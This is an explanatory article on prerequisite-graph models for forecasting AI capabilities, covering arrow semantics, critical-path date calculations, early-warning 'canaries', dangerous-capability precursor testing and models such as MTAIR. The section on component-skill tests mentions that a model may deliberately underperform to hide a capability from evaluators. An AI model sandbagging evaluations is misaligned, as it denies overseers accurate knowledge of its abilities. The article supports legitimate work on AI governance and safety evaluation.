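# Prerequisite-graph models of AI capability development

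## What a prerequisite graph of AI capabilities is

A prerequisite graph of artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities is a network in which each point stands for something AI systems may come to do, and each arrow runs from one capability to another that depends on it. Forecasters and policy researchers draw such graphs to work out what has to happen before an important capability appears, and in what order. Some graphs show only the order, while others include costs or durations so that researchers can calculate a date.

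The points are the graph's nodes, and the capability that the forecaster cares about is its target. Take as the target an AI system that runs a scientific experiment unaided, and suppose that three other skills lead up to it:

```
writing code ──> using tools ──────────> running an experiment unaided


^
keeping track of a long task ────────────────────────┘
```

The arrow from writing code to using tools reflects the idea that a model able to write short programs can use them to operate other software. Two arrows end at the target because an experiment requires both using instruments and remembering its purpose from one day to the next. The example is a toy, not a claim about which of these skills today's systems lack, but researchers do watch skills like these. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), coding came up eight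 times when participants named milestones or evidence that would change their view. Several also pointed to the time horizon, a measure from the nonprofit METR of how long a task, timed by how long skilled humans take, an AI system can complete at a stated success rate.

A weight is a number attached to a node or an arrow. It may stand for months of research, money, a probability, or training compute, which is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Some forecasters instead use effective compute, which accounts for improvements in algorithms. If a new method gets the same performance from half the arithmetic, each operation counts double. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, points out that training compute is an input to a model, not a capability in itself. A graph weighted by compute therefore needs an assumption about how much compute each skill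 requires.

### What an arrow means

The people who draw a prerequisite graph decide how strong a relationship its arrows represent. In *Artificial Canaries*, a proposal for finding early warning signs of major AI advances, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) use an arrow from A to B to mean at minimum that progress on A will allow further progress on B. They add that a study can use a stricter definition, in which progress on A is necessary for progress on B. A is then a hard prerequisite, meaning that B can't be reached without it. A soft prerequisite only makes B cheaper or quicker to reach.

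A regulator worried about AI systems running unaided experiments can safely wait for tool use to appear before acting only if tool use is a hard prerequisite. If it is a soft one, a company with enough money might develop a system that runs such experiments without tool use, at greater expense.

Software engineers can find out by experiment how strongly one change depends on another. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) is a benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks. It tests AI agents on successive changes that programmers made to seven software projects, and it includes graphs of 101 such changes. A dependency counts as strong if removing the earlier change makes the later software fail to build or fail its tests, and as weak if the software only works less well. Forecasters can't rerun the last few years of AI history without tool use, so when they mark an arrow between capabilities as hard, they rely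 on judgement or indirect evidence.

When two arrows end at the same node, a reader also has to know whether the target needs both of the earlier skills or only one. Skills that are all required are joint prerequisites (an AND relation), and skills of which any one is enough are alternative prerequisites (an OR relation). Both are drawn the same way, and different fields assume different meanings. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026), a paper on AI systems built from several components, treats each arrow in an ordinary directed graph as sufficient by itself, so all arrows into a node are alternatives. Such a graph can't directly show a task that needs several things at once, such as answering a question, which the system in the paper's example can do only if it understands the user's intent, knows the user's context and has access to a database. Showing this requires either an artificial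 node that means "all of these" or a hypergraph, in which a single arrow can start from several nodes. Project planners instead treat the arrows into a node as joint prerequisites. *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) assumes that a job with several arrows leading to it can't start until all of the earlier jobs are complete.

Suppose that tool use arrives in year one, the ability to keep track of a long task arrives in year four, and the target capability takes one more year once its prerequisites are met. If the target needs both skills (joint prerequisites), it arrives in year five. If either skill is enough (alternatives), it arrives in year two. If the skills help but aren't required (soft prerequisites), the date can't be calculated without estimating how much time each skill saves.

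The readings also differ in what evidence would count against them. A single system that ran experiments while losing track of long tasks would refute the claim that both skills are necessary. The same system would be consistent with the claim that the skills are alternatives, provided that it could use tools. It would also be consistent with the soft reading, under which a skill only reduces the resources needed to reach the target. Testing that reading requires comparing the resources needed with and without the skill. Soft prerequisites are therefore much harder to disprove than hard ones, which is partly why they are easier to believe.

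A realistic graph of AI capabilities probably contains both required prerequisites and interchangeable ones. For example, a system might keep track of a long task either by holding the whole record in its working input or by writing notes to a file and rereading them, and it might need tools in either case. A graph drawn with only one style of arrow cannot show which prerequisites are required and which are alternatives.

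### Why the graph must not contain loops

Kelley and Walker number the points in a project so that every arrow runs from a lower number to a higher one. This works only if no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. Suppose a forecaster adds an arrow from running experiments back to writing code, reasoning that AI systems that run experiments on AI training will help produce better programmers. Writing code would then need a number both lower and higher than the number for running experiments. If the arrows are hard, neither skill can ever come first. If they are soft, the loop may fairly describe how the two skills improve each other, but it doesn't give an order for them.

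The usual way to remove a loop is to split one of its nodes by level. Writing short programs comes before the experiment and writing large systems comes after it, so the loop becomes a chain. The result is a directed acyclic graph (DAG), which gives only a partial order. In the example, no path connects writing code and keeping track of a long task, so either could come first.

### What a node stands for

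"Writing code" can refer to a particular model's skill at turning a description into a working program. It can also refer to a research advance, such as the discovery of a training method that yields models with that skill, or to a public milestone, such as the day a model first passes 90% on a coding benchmark.

The meaning of an arrow depends on what the nodes represent. A hard arrow from one skill to another means that a model lacking the first will also lack the second. A hard arrow from one research advance to another means that people had to find the first before they could find the second, which is a fact about researchers and their methods. An arrow between two benchmark scores is usually shorthand for one of these relations, because a score does not cause anything.

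Cremer and Whittlestone deliberately allow many kinds of node. Their list of possible indicators includes new algorithms, solutions to known technical problems (such as deep learning's need for large amounts of data) and useful applications such as summarising text. Their precedents for the idea of key underlying capabilities are also mixed. One is a musical protolanguage, an ability hypothesised to have enabled grammar in early humans. Another is stochastic gradient descent, which arguably laid the foundation for fast progress in image recognition and translation. It is a technique for training a neural network through many small corrections, not a skill that a model has. This breadth suits a method meant for many purposes, but evidence about one kind of arrow does not carry over to another. For example, an experiment in which models always learned to add before they learned to multiply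 would not show whether researchers must make their discoveries in a fixed order.

Costa gives the clearest account of the gap between a skill and a score. Without its subscripts, the formula is

Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

where Y is the published score and θ is the model's underlying ability. The function h stands for a particular version of a benchmark, p for the prompts or agent software around the model, r for the computing budget it gets while answering, j for the judge or scoring procedure, and ε for noise. Costa offers this as bookkeeping and does not fit it to data, but it makes the point that a score can cross a threshold because somebody changed p or r while θ stayed where it was.

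Revisions to a benchmark have a similar effect. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured on two versions of its time-horizon test. A doubling of the time horizon on the older version corresponded to an increase by a factor of about 2.3 on the newer one. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from just over 2 to about 2.6. Still, a node defined as "reaches a time horizon of 40 hours" is incomplete unless its definition includes the test version.

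Many disputes about AI progress come from confusing these meanings. Asked whether AI can "use tools", one person cites a paper in which a model operated a web browser, a second has seen an ordinary product fail at the same job, and a third is waiting for a benchmark result. All three may have their facts right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a related confusion over artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level. Language models drafted this RAND review, and human researchers checked and revised it. It notes that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be correct, because one is predicting when the capability will exist and the other when it will affect society. In a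 2023 survey of AI researchers that the review cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The review also finds that substantial disagreement remains when people share definitions and data, so defining the graph's nodes more clearly would resolve only part of it.

### From missile schedules to maps of AI

Engineers were drawing networks of this kind in the late 1950s. In late 1956 the chemical company DuPont began to look into using computers to manage large construction projects, and the computer maker Remington Rand lent it James Kelley, who worked out the critical path method with DuPont's Morgan Walker. Their main step was to separate planning from scheduling. A planner first writes down only which jobs must come before which (workers must build the forms before they pour the concrete) and adds durations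 afterwards. The earliest time for any point j in the project is then

t(j) = max [t(i) + y(i, j)]

taken over every point i with a job leading directly to j, where y(i, j) is the duration of that job. The maximum is the AND relation in mathematical form: the slowest predecessor decides. The chain of jobs with no time to spare is the critical path, and a delay anywhere along it delays the whole project by as much.

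The U.S. Navy built a very similar system at almost the same time for its Polaris missile. The historical survey *Project network models past, present, and future* traces both methods to older tools such as flow diagrams and Gantt charts, which show tasks as bars along a calendar. The Navy's version, PERT (Program Evaluation Research Task), is the closer ancestor of AI forecasting because it dealt with research. The U.S. Navy Special Projects Office's *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1* (1958) explains why this was difficult. The planners were trying to schedule "intellectual activity", they had little comparable experience, and unpredictable results would keep forcing changes to the plan. Engineers told the team that the only realistic estimate was a range of times. These problems are greater for AI, since the Navy at least knew what a finished missile had to do.

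The same report criticizes badly defined nodes. Milestones on the Navy's existing charts used words like "evaluate" and "test", which left a lot of room for interpretation about when they had been achieved. The Navy and its contractors could understand "successful test" differently.

In the 1960s planners extended the approach from projects to whole fields of technology. Honeywell's PATTERN project built a relevance tree, a diagram that breaks an objective down into the technologies that serve it, with numbers for how much each one matters. The company's own experts chose these numbers, making thousands of separate judgements. Technology roadmaps also came into wide use, but the term is loose. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) counts eight purposes for roadmaps and eight graphical formats, only one of which is a graph. The best-known roadmap,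 that of the American semiconductor industry, includes a trend line. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020), the industry wrote Moore's Law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, into its formal plan.

Gruetzemacher and Paradice wanted to apply directed graphs to human-level AI (the HLAI of their title). A 2009 workshop had tried to write a roadmap but ended with a loose arrangement of milestones. Later papers listed likely ingredients, such as an intuitive grasp of physics and the ability to learn how to learn, but did not show how one led to another. According to Gruetzemacher and Paradice, nobody had yet made a true map, meaning a directed graph.

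They proposed borrowing from scenario planning, the practice of preparing for several possible futures at once. Most of its methods handle a few scenarios, but scenario mapping methods can handle any number, arranging them as nodes in a network with arrows for causal relations. They preferred scenario network mapping, which typically produces 30 to 50 scenarios in workshops of about 20 people over several days. It treats every node as a whole, as part of something larger and as a system of smaller parts, so "using tools" could be expanded into its own graph. They also considered the fuzzy cognitive map, which puts weights on the arrows and can combine expert opinion with economic and technical indicators into a numerical forecast. For gathering opinions, they suggested a public wiki of proposed designs or repeated rounds of online surveys, which elsewhere had drawn on up to 500 experts.

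The paper proposes making such a map but does not contain one. It acknowledges that planners usually apply these techniques to market forces and other conditions around a technology, and seldom to its technical parts. It cites the failure of the 2009 roadmap as the best evidence for trying something new. Although that failure is a reason to drop the old method, it gives little reason to trust the new one. The paper also argues that there is little downside, because the worst outcome would be an updated map that taught people little. Cremer and Whittlestone are more cautious, writing that for very broad questions, numbers on a causal graph may convey a false sense of certainty.

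Forecasters disagree about whether such graphs are useful, and for what. Cremer and Whittlestone propose using them for early warning, by identifying the milestones on which many others depend and watching those, without trying to date the target. Modellers who do want dates assign weights to the nodes and arrows, then calculate when the target could be reached and what it would cost. Scenario planners use the graph as a technology tree, in which players or officials choose a branch to pursue and see what follows. For them, a graph can be useful without being an accurate forecast. Other forecasters use surveys, prediction markets, projections of computing power or the extension of past trends, none of which requires a list of prerequisites. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a notable success for trend extension. In a 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of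 the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a machine would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997.

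## The case for graphs as a source of early warnings

Surveys of AI experts give a wide spread of dates for the arrival of human-level AI. Cremer and Whittlestone think this spread gives governments little to act on. Respondents get no training in forecasting, and nobody knows which of them to believe. The dates also don't explain why the experts disagree or what would change their minds. Projects that track AI progress follow many indicators but don't systematically try to work out which ones matter most for later, more serious developments.

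A map of dependencies could help researchers find where they disagree and help officials track progress, without anyone having to predict a date. Two researchers whose forecasts are thirty years apart may disagree about a single arrow on the map, such as whether an AI system needs a better memory before it can do ordinary office work. Once the arrow is drawn, they can argue about it, and each can name a result that would change their mind. The map also gives an official with a small staff a short list of milestones to follow.

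Cremer and Whittlestone think such a list can be made because capabilities in engineering and in cognitive development emerge in sequence, and some of them make many others possible. This is an argument by analogy, and AI capabilities may not develop the same way.

### From interviews to canaries

Cremer and Whittlestone first set out the method in a 2020 workshop paper, *Canaries in Technology Mines*, and revised it in their 2021 article. It starts with an event that somebody already worries about, such as the automation of half of all jobs. They say that one of its limitations is that it does not help choose the event.

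The organisers then interview experts to collect milestones. For human-level AI, the experts would include psychologists, philosophers and specialists in animal cognition as well as computer scientists. It is better to ask machine learning researchers about the limits of the methods they use every day, and to ask psychologists which human abilities machines lack. Cremer and Whittlestone advise against asking a machine learning researcher to list the steps to human-level AI, because no researcher has expertise in that. Each limitation the experts name becomes a milestone. For example, "needs too much data" becomes "learns efficiently from small amounts of data". A survey of a larger group can then check which milestones most experts accept.

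Next, experts draw the arrows. In the 2020 version, they attend a workshop, receive brief training and split into groups with mixed expertise, each of which draws a graph. The organisers keep what the graphs have in common, lead a discussion of the rest and hold a vote if disagreement remains. The 2021 version also allows individuals to draw their own graphs first, or everyone to work on one graph from the start. Cremer and Whittlestone argue that researchers already rely on private graphs like these whenever they choose one project over another. Drawing a graph together exposes their assumptions to criticism.

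The last step is to pick the canaries, the milestones worth watching. In 2020 the rule was to choose the nodes with the most outgoing arrows. The 2021 article added bottlenecks, meaning nodes that offer the only way to something important. The following graph has seven milestones, with G as the target:

```
A ──┬──> C ──┐
    ├──> E ──┼──> F ──> G
    └──> D ──┘
         ^
B ───────┘
```

Suppose that the arrows into a node are alternatives.

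| Node | Outgoing arrows | Can G still arrive without it? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | Yes, through B, D and F |
| B | 1 | Yes, through A |
| C | 1 | Yes, through D or E |
| D | 1 | Yes, through C or E |
| E | 1 | Yes, through C or D |
| F | 1 | No |

Counting arrows selects A, whose arrival would make progress likely on three other milestones. But G can be reached without A. Every route to G passes through F, so F is the bottleneck, even though it has only one outgoing arrow and the 2020 rule would not have selected it. A gives the earlier warning, but officials who saw no sign of A couldn't conclude that G was far off. They could conclude that from the absence of F, but once F arrives, G is only one step away.

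The result changes if the arrows mark joint prerequisites. Removing any of the six earlier nodes then blocks G, so the bottleneck rule selects all six. The rule narrows the list only if the experts have recorded where alternative routes exist, which Cremer and Whittlestone's minimal arrow doesn't show. The arrow count also depends on how finely the experts divide skills. If they treat C and E as one skill, A has two outgoing arrows instead of three. Cremer and Whittlestone let the experts and organisers decide how many arrows are enough.

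### High-level machine intelligence

Cremer and Whittlestone's fuller illustration concerns high-level machine intelligence, which they define as AI that matches an average adult on the main cognitive measures required for economically relevant tasks. They drew the milestones from interviews with 25 experts about the limitations of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks). The experts were nine specialists in machine learning, five in other computer science related to AI, three philosophers, two cognitive psychologists, two mathematicians, and four people who worked in animal cognition, neuroscience, neuro-informatics and engineering. The interviewer asked open questions, such as what deep learning would never be able to do.

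The answers became 34 milestones, ranging from grammar, which today's language models handle easily, to causal reasoning and conscious perception. Cremer and Whittlestone then drew the arrows between them without the experts. They hypothesised, for instance, that a system needs to form abstract concepts before it can account for things it can't observe, and that this in turn matters for reasoning about causes.

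The 2021 map produced three candidate canaries. The first is the ability to form disentangled representations with variable binding, which means separating an input into parts and attaching symbols to them so that the system can reuse the parts elsewhere. Cremer and Whittlestone expect this to support grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory. The second canary is flexible memory itself, the ability to store knowledge in a form that the system can retrieve and update in new situations. The third, positing unobservables, is the ability to use concepts that aren't visible in a scene, such as number or intention. It was not among the 2020 canaries.

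They draw one arrow into flexible memory, from the first canary, because a system can't store detailed raw input without compressing it. They draw five arrows out. To reinterpret old data, learn continually, or learn from data that keep changing, a system has to retrieve and alter what it stored. When rewards come long after actions, it has to remember what it did. To draw an analogy, it has to recall earlier observations and compare them.

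These arguments are plausible, but none is experimental evidence, and nobody checked whether the 25 experts would have drawn the same arrows. The interviews therefore support the choice of milestones much better than the choice of canaries, which depends entirely on the arrows. The 2020 paper calls the exercise a "partial implementation" and presents the map as one of many possible ones. It also cites a survey by Baum and colleagues in which experts found many different relationships between AI milestones plausible.

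How capabilities are grouped into nodes can also affect which nodes qualify as canaries. Representation, variable binding and disentanglement are separate entries in the list of 34, but they share one node on the map. Cremer and Whittlestone had good reason to combine them, since the interviewees' terms overlap. But a combined node has the outgoing arrows of all its parts, which makes it more likely to qualify.

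### Voter manipulation

Cremer and Whittlestone only sketch the second illustration, which is about identifying advances that would make it cheaper or more effective to manipulate elections with algorithms. They acknowledge that researchers dispute how much effect such attempts have had so far. They would start by interviewing people who run online political campaigns, including those at foreign consulting firms and in government operations, because these people know which technical obstacles they still face.

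When the article appeared in 2021, one likely obstacle was that social bots, automated accounts that pose as people, conversed poorly. Users often left a chat once they noticed they were talking to one. Cremer and Whittlestone assume, for the sake of the example, that the interviews confirm language processing as the bottleneck. A workshop of machine learning researchers, developmental linguists and evolutionary biologists would then map the milestones that lead to more convincing bots. One possible canary is sentiment analysis, software that detects the emotional tone of a text. A regulator could respond by monitoring that research or restricting access to it.

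No interviews or workshop took place, so the choice of sentiment analysis only illustrates what an answer would look like. But the example has an advantage over high-level machine intelligence, because some people work on the problem every day and can say what stops them. Cremer and Whittlestone expect narrow, near-term questions to give more reliable maps.

In 2020, Cremer and Whittlestone announced a full study with a broader range of experts. No published study seems to have taken an expert group through all three steps since then. When they republished their 2021 article as a book chapter in 2024, they still left the practical test to future work in the conclusion.

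### Numbers and false alarms

Cremer and Whittlestone neither recommend weights nor rule them out. They left weights off their own map partly to avoid false precision and partly because the interviewees had described limitations so abstractly that a number on an arrow would have meant little. They think weights could usefully distinguish strong relationships from weak ones in a narrow field with more evidence.

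They also accept that some canaries will be false alarms. They argue that the threshold for calling something a canary should be low, because it is better to spend slightly too much on monitoring milestones that turn out not to matter than to miss a major change. This argument depends on the response costing much less than the harm. Suppose that monitoring a milestone costs 1 unit and that an unforeseen harm would cost 100. Monitoring is worthwhile if it has more than a 1% chance of preventing the harm. If the response were instead to halt development, at a cost of 40 units, the chance would have to exceed 40%. A low threshold therefore makes sense for choosing which milestones to monitor, but not for deciding when to stop a company from training a model.

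Cremer and Whittlestone concede that a wrong map could draw attention away from more important issues. They argue that governments would otherwise make no preparations or follow the guesses of individual scholars, and they expect those guesses to be wrong more often than the judgement of a diverse group. They add that only trying the method and tracking its predictions over time could show how accurate it is.

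Cremer and Whittlestone raise a harder objection about timing. A warning is useful only if it comes some time before the event, and some canaries could set off very rapid progress. An undated graph doesn't show whether a canary comes ten years or ten days before the event. They suggest that later studies add estimates of timescale to the graph. This would bring back some of the dating that the method was meant to avoid, although roughly estimating the gap between two milestones is less demanding than predicting a date for human-level AI.

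The map could also speed up the research it covers. A good list of the milestones that unlock many others is also a good research agenda, and AI companies can read it as easily as regulators can. Cremer and Whittlestone call for caution but judge that the benefits are likely to outweigh this risk. Keeping the map secret would fit poorly with their proposal, because they want the canaries to prompt public debate, for example in citizen juries that include people the technology would affect.

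### Tests of component skills

Companies that build advanced models use similar reasoning when they test for dangerous capabilities. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the procedure implied by the safety plans that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2023 and 2024. Evaluators first consider how a future model could cause harm, then choose precursor capabilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous capability. For instance, a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. The evaluators design tasks that stand in for the precursors and try to get the current model to do them. If it succeeds, the company stops development or deployment until it has sufficient precautions.

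Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, propose sorting precursors into zones by how close they are to a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Companies would report each precursor to a government AI safety institute as soon as internal tests revealed it, before releasing the model. At the time, outsiders often learned of test results much later. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 but did not publish the system card, which included its risk ratings, until August. Pistillo and Stix would let the institutes classify the information if necessary. Classification would limit leaks of research ideas but shut out the public, whom Cremer and Whittlestone want to involve. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) goes further and proposes that standards bodies agree on a common list of precursors, which all companies would use in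 place of their own differing thresholds.

Cremer and Whittlestone want people to react when a milestone arrives, and a soft prerequisite is good enough for that. But a company that keeps training because its model failed the precursor tests is relying on the absence of a milestone, which is safe only if the precursor is a hard prerequisite, like F in the seven-node graph and unlike A. Barnett and Thiergart find no good method for establishing that one capability must come before another, and conclude that developers can't currently justify that assumption rigorously. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats whether precursors always come first as an open question.

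A hard prerequisite can still fail as a warning if the dangerous capability follows too quickly. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a case in which the precursor and the dangerous capability both appear between two scheduled tests. Since the precursor might emerge the day after a test, a reliable warning requires

gap between capabilities ≥ time between tests + time needed to respond

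If tests run every six months and safeguards take three months to install, the gap between the two capabilities has to be at least nine months. Barnett and Thiergart know of no way to predict its size. Both capabilities might also arise together from a common cause, leaving no gap.

Evaluators may also fail to bring out a skill the model already has, because their methods are poor or the model deliberately underperforms. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests and justify them to outside experts, and that high-risk development be halted if the justification is inadequate. They think several of these assumptions cannot be justified at present, so a regulator applying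 the rule strictly would have to halt such development even when the tests found no precursors.

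## The case for graphs that calculate dates and costs

Forecasters can attach weights to the nodes of a graph to estimate how much warning a canary gives. They can use the same weights to work out which prerequisite is holding up the target, how much a delay at one point would matter, and what the whole route would cost. Even inaccurate weights can be useful because, like the graph's arrows, they open a forecaster's assumptions to criticism.

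### How weights produce a date

Suppose that each node stands for a research advance and has up to two weights. One is the research time it takes once its prerequisites are in place. The other is the effective compute it requires, as a multiple of today's level. If all the arrows mark joint prerequisites, the date of a node is the later of two things:

date = max [ date of last prerequisite + research time, year effective compute reaches the threshold ]

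This is Kelley and Walker's rule for construction projects, with compute added as another prerequisite. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, it reaches K times today's level after log K / log g years.

Take four advances, with D as the target:

```
A ───┬───────┐
     v       v
B ─> C ────> D
```

| Node | Needs | Research time | Date at tenfold yearly growth | Date at threefold yearly growth |
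|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | 1 year | 1 | 1 |
| B | Nothing | 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| C | A, B and 100 times today's effective compute | 1 year | 3 | 4.2 |
| D | A and C | 1 year | 4 | 5.2 |

At tenfold growth, effective compute reaches C's threshold in year 2. Researchers can't start on C before then anyway, because B takes two years. They finish C in year 3 and D in year 4. The critical path runs through B, C and D, while A could take an extra year without delaying the others.

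At threefold growth, researchers still finish their work on C in year 3, but they have to wait until about year 4.2 for enough compute. D arrives in about year 5.2. The compute threshold now sets the date, so B could take 1.2 years longer without delaying D.

The changeover comes at growth of about 4.6 times a year, the rate at which compute reaches the threshold in three years. A government that slowed growth from tenfold to fivefold would not delay D, but slowing it to threefold would delay D by more than a year. If growth were already threefold, a company that hired more people to finish B early would not reach D any sooner. These effects can't be calculated from an undated graph.

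The rule assumes that researchers can do their year of work on C with smaller computers while they wait for the compute threshold. If they need the full amount of compute before they can begin, the year of work comes after the threshold, and D is delayed to year 6.2 at threefold growth. At tenfold growth the date stays the same, because B and the compute both arrive in year 2. A forecaster has to decide which assumption is right for each node.

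### Adding up the costs

Now suppose that advances A, B, C and D cost 1, 2, 5 and 4 units of money. D needs all the others, so the total cost of reaching it is 12. But a program that works through the graph node by node, adding each node's own cost to its prerequisites' totals, would count A twice. It would correctly calculate the total for C as 5 + 1 + 2 = 8, but it would calculate the total for D as 4 + 8 + 1 = 13, adding A's cost again even though C's total already includes it.

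This method counts a node once for every path from it to the target. A has two such paths, one through C and one direct. The direct arrow doesn't change the date, since A always comes before C, but it adds a unit to the cost. In a large graph, where one basic advance may support the target through hundreds of paths, the error can be enormous. The remedy is to list each node the target depends on once, then add up their costs.

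Alternative prerequisites complicate the calculation, because choosing the cheapest option for each node may not minimize the total cost. Suppose the target requires both X and Y. X requires either P or Q, and Y requires either Q or R. P and R cost 3 each, and Q costs 4. Choosing the cheaper option for each node means paying 6 for P and R, when Q alone would satisfy both nodes for 4.

### What uncertainty does to the date

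Nobody knows how long an unfinished piece of research will take. Suppose a target has two prerequisites, each equally likely to take one year or three. Each takes two years on average, but the expected wait for the target depends on the type of arrow and on whether the prerequisites tend to be quick or slow together.

| How the times vary | Target needs both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 2.5 years | 1.5 years |
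| Always together | 2 years | 2 years |

If the target needs both prerequisites and their times are independent, the wait is one year only when both are quick, and the chance of that is one in four. Otherwise it is three years, so the average is 2.5. If either prerequisite is enough, the wait is three years only when both are slow, and the average is 1.5. If the two times always move together, the wait is the same as for one prerequisite.

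A forecaster who enters the average of two years for each prerequisite always gets two years, which is too early for independent joint prerequisites and too late for independent alternatives. The error grows with the number of prerequisites. With ten independent joint prerequisites, the target almost certainly takes three years, because it is very unlikely that all ten will be quick. With ten independent alternatives, it almost certainly takes one year.

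Real prerequisites probably fall between the two rows of the table. The same computers, researchers and money contribute to many advances, so these often arrive early or late together. With a correlation of ρ between the two prerequisites here, the expected wait is 2.5 − ρ/2 years if the target needs both and 1.5 + ρ/2 years if either is enough. A forecaster who ignores a positive correlation will therefore predict too late a date if the target needs both and too early a date if either is enough.

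Correlation also affects how much time a company can save by spending more. A company that funds two independent alternatives instead of one cuts its expected wait from two years to 1.5. If both depend on the same unsolved problem and always finish at the same time, the second project costs just as much but saves no time.

A forecaster can list every combination of values by hand when only a few weights are uncertain, but twenty weights with two possible values each give more than a million combinations. Monte Carlo simulation samples combinations at random instead. The computer draws a value for every uncertain weight, works through the graph once to get a date, and repeats this thousands of times. The estimated probability that the target arrives by 2035, for example, is the share of runs in which it does.

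In the four-node example, suppose effective compute is equally likely to grow threefold or tenfold a year. D then arrives in year 5.2 in half the runs and in year 4 in the other half, for an average of 4.6. Entering the average growth of 6.5 times a year would give year 4, because at that rate compute never causes a delay. The simulation also shows how often each constraint determines the date, which here is half the time for compute and half for B. More runs reduce the sampling error, but they can't correct a wrong arrow or a bad guess about a weight.

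Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, reviewed a simple model of this kind in a survey of forecasting methods. The model estimates when whole brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a human brain on a computer, will arrive. Emulation requires four things together: powerful enough hardware, a project with the money to buy it, scans of sufficient resolution, and enough neuroscience to turn a scan into a working model. In each simulated run, emulation arrives when the last of the four does. The model's median arrival date is 2064, with a 25% probability of arrival by 2050.

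The model draws the four dates independently, but as Epoch AI point out, better scanning would probably speed up neuroscience. If, for example, each of four ingredients had a 70% chance of being ready by 2050, the chance of all four being ready would be 24% if they were independent and 70% if they always moved together. Positive correlation would make the date when all four are ready earlier, even if the forecast for each ingredient stayed the same.

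### Counting insights without ordering them

The Median Group, a small research group, built a much simpler model. Its members listed the major technical insights in the history of AI and asked what share of the insights needed for AGI the list covers. Users can supply their own probabilities for that share or use a standard statistical distribution. According to Epoch AI, the model then fits a straight line to the number of insights since 1945 that were at least as significant as the long short-term memory network, a 1990s design for processing sequences. It extends the line to estimate when the last insight will arrive.

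If insights have come at a steady pace for 80 years and researchers already have 80% of those needed, the rest will take another 20 years at that pace. If they have half, the rest will take 80 years, and if they have a tenth, 720 years. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumed share, for which there is hardly any evidence. With the settings that Epoch AI reviewed, the model gives a 4% chance of AGI or similarly transformative AI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median after the year 3000.

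The straight line is also questionable. Researchers may have found the easiest insights first, which would make the forecast too early, or growing investment may speed up discovery, which would make it too late. Members of Epoch AI's staff weighted five models by how much they trusted each, and gave this one 3% of the total weight.

The model has nodes but no arrows, since any missing insight counts as much as any other. The lack of arrows may matter less than one would expect, because a count works as long as the pace of discovery stays steady. In the four-node example at tenfold growth, one advance arrives each year, so someone who had seen only A and B could correctly predict all four by year 4 by extending the line. At threefold growth, the same person would see the same first two years and make the same prediction, but D would arrive 1.2 years late. A count can't be used to foresee a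 bottleneck like this. The Median Group also deliberately left computing power out of the model to isolate the effect of new ideas.

### Several routes to one target

The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) took the opposite approach and tried to include almost everything people disagree about. Its nodes include hypotheses, budgets and laws as well as technologies. The timing part of its graph, which the team described in 2021, estimates when machines will be able to do, or quickly learn to do, almost all economically important information-processing work.

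The graph first calculates how much compute a single project could afford in each year:

compute available = project budget ÷ cost per unit of compute

If budgets double each year while the cost per unit of compute falls by a third, the compute available triples each year. The budget starts at the cost of the most expensive AI project up to 2021, grows at the recent rapid rate for an uncertain number of years, and then grows with the world economy. It rises further if companies race each other, and it can reach about 1% of the richest country's economic output if a government starts a project on the scale of the Apollo programme. The cost per unit falls while chip makers can keep packing more transistors onto flat silicon chips. After that, it falls at a new, uncertain rate and may stop falling in any year.

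This compute feeds into seven routes, including current deep learning, simulated evolution, brain emulation and a catch-all for methods that nobody has thought of yet. Most of the routes need hardware and software, which are joint prerequisites, and brain emulation also has to overcome legal and social resistance. The routes themselves are alternatives. The date of the target is therefore

date = earliest, over all routes, of [ later of hardware date and software date ]

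Both operations can distort the result. A forecaster who takes the earliest of several uncertain dates is likely to pick a route whose date happens to be too early. Taking the later of two dates has the opposite effect. The MTAIR team recognised both problems but didn't know which was larger, so it left them uncorrected.

The graph can also account for correlation between routes. One of its nodes is the hypothesis that few environments reliably produce general intelligence. If this is true, developers will struggle to find suitable training data for deep learning and suitable environments for simulated evolution. Each run of the simulation can set the hypothesis to true or false once, delaying both routes if it is true and neither if it is false. The graph then shows why the two delays are correlated, and modelers don't have to guess a correlation coefficient.

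The drawback of this detail is that the team had to put something in every node. It wasn't sure how to model software progress for approaches that combine neural networks with hand-written rules, so it asked readers for suggestions. For the catch-all route, it reasoned that the field had produced about six plausible methods in 65 years, which implies roughly a 9% chance of a new one each year. It planned to guess how likely such a method would be to succeed. The graph also excludes loops, so it can't show early AI systems raising economic output and thereby the budgets for later ones. MTAIR is better at showing in one place how arguments about neuroscience, evolution and chip prices affect the same date than at producing a date readers can trust.

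### From a saturated benchmark to a superhuman coder

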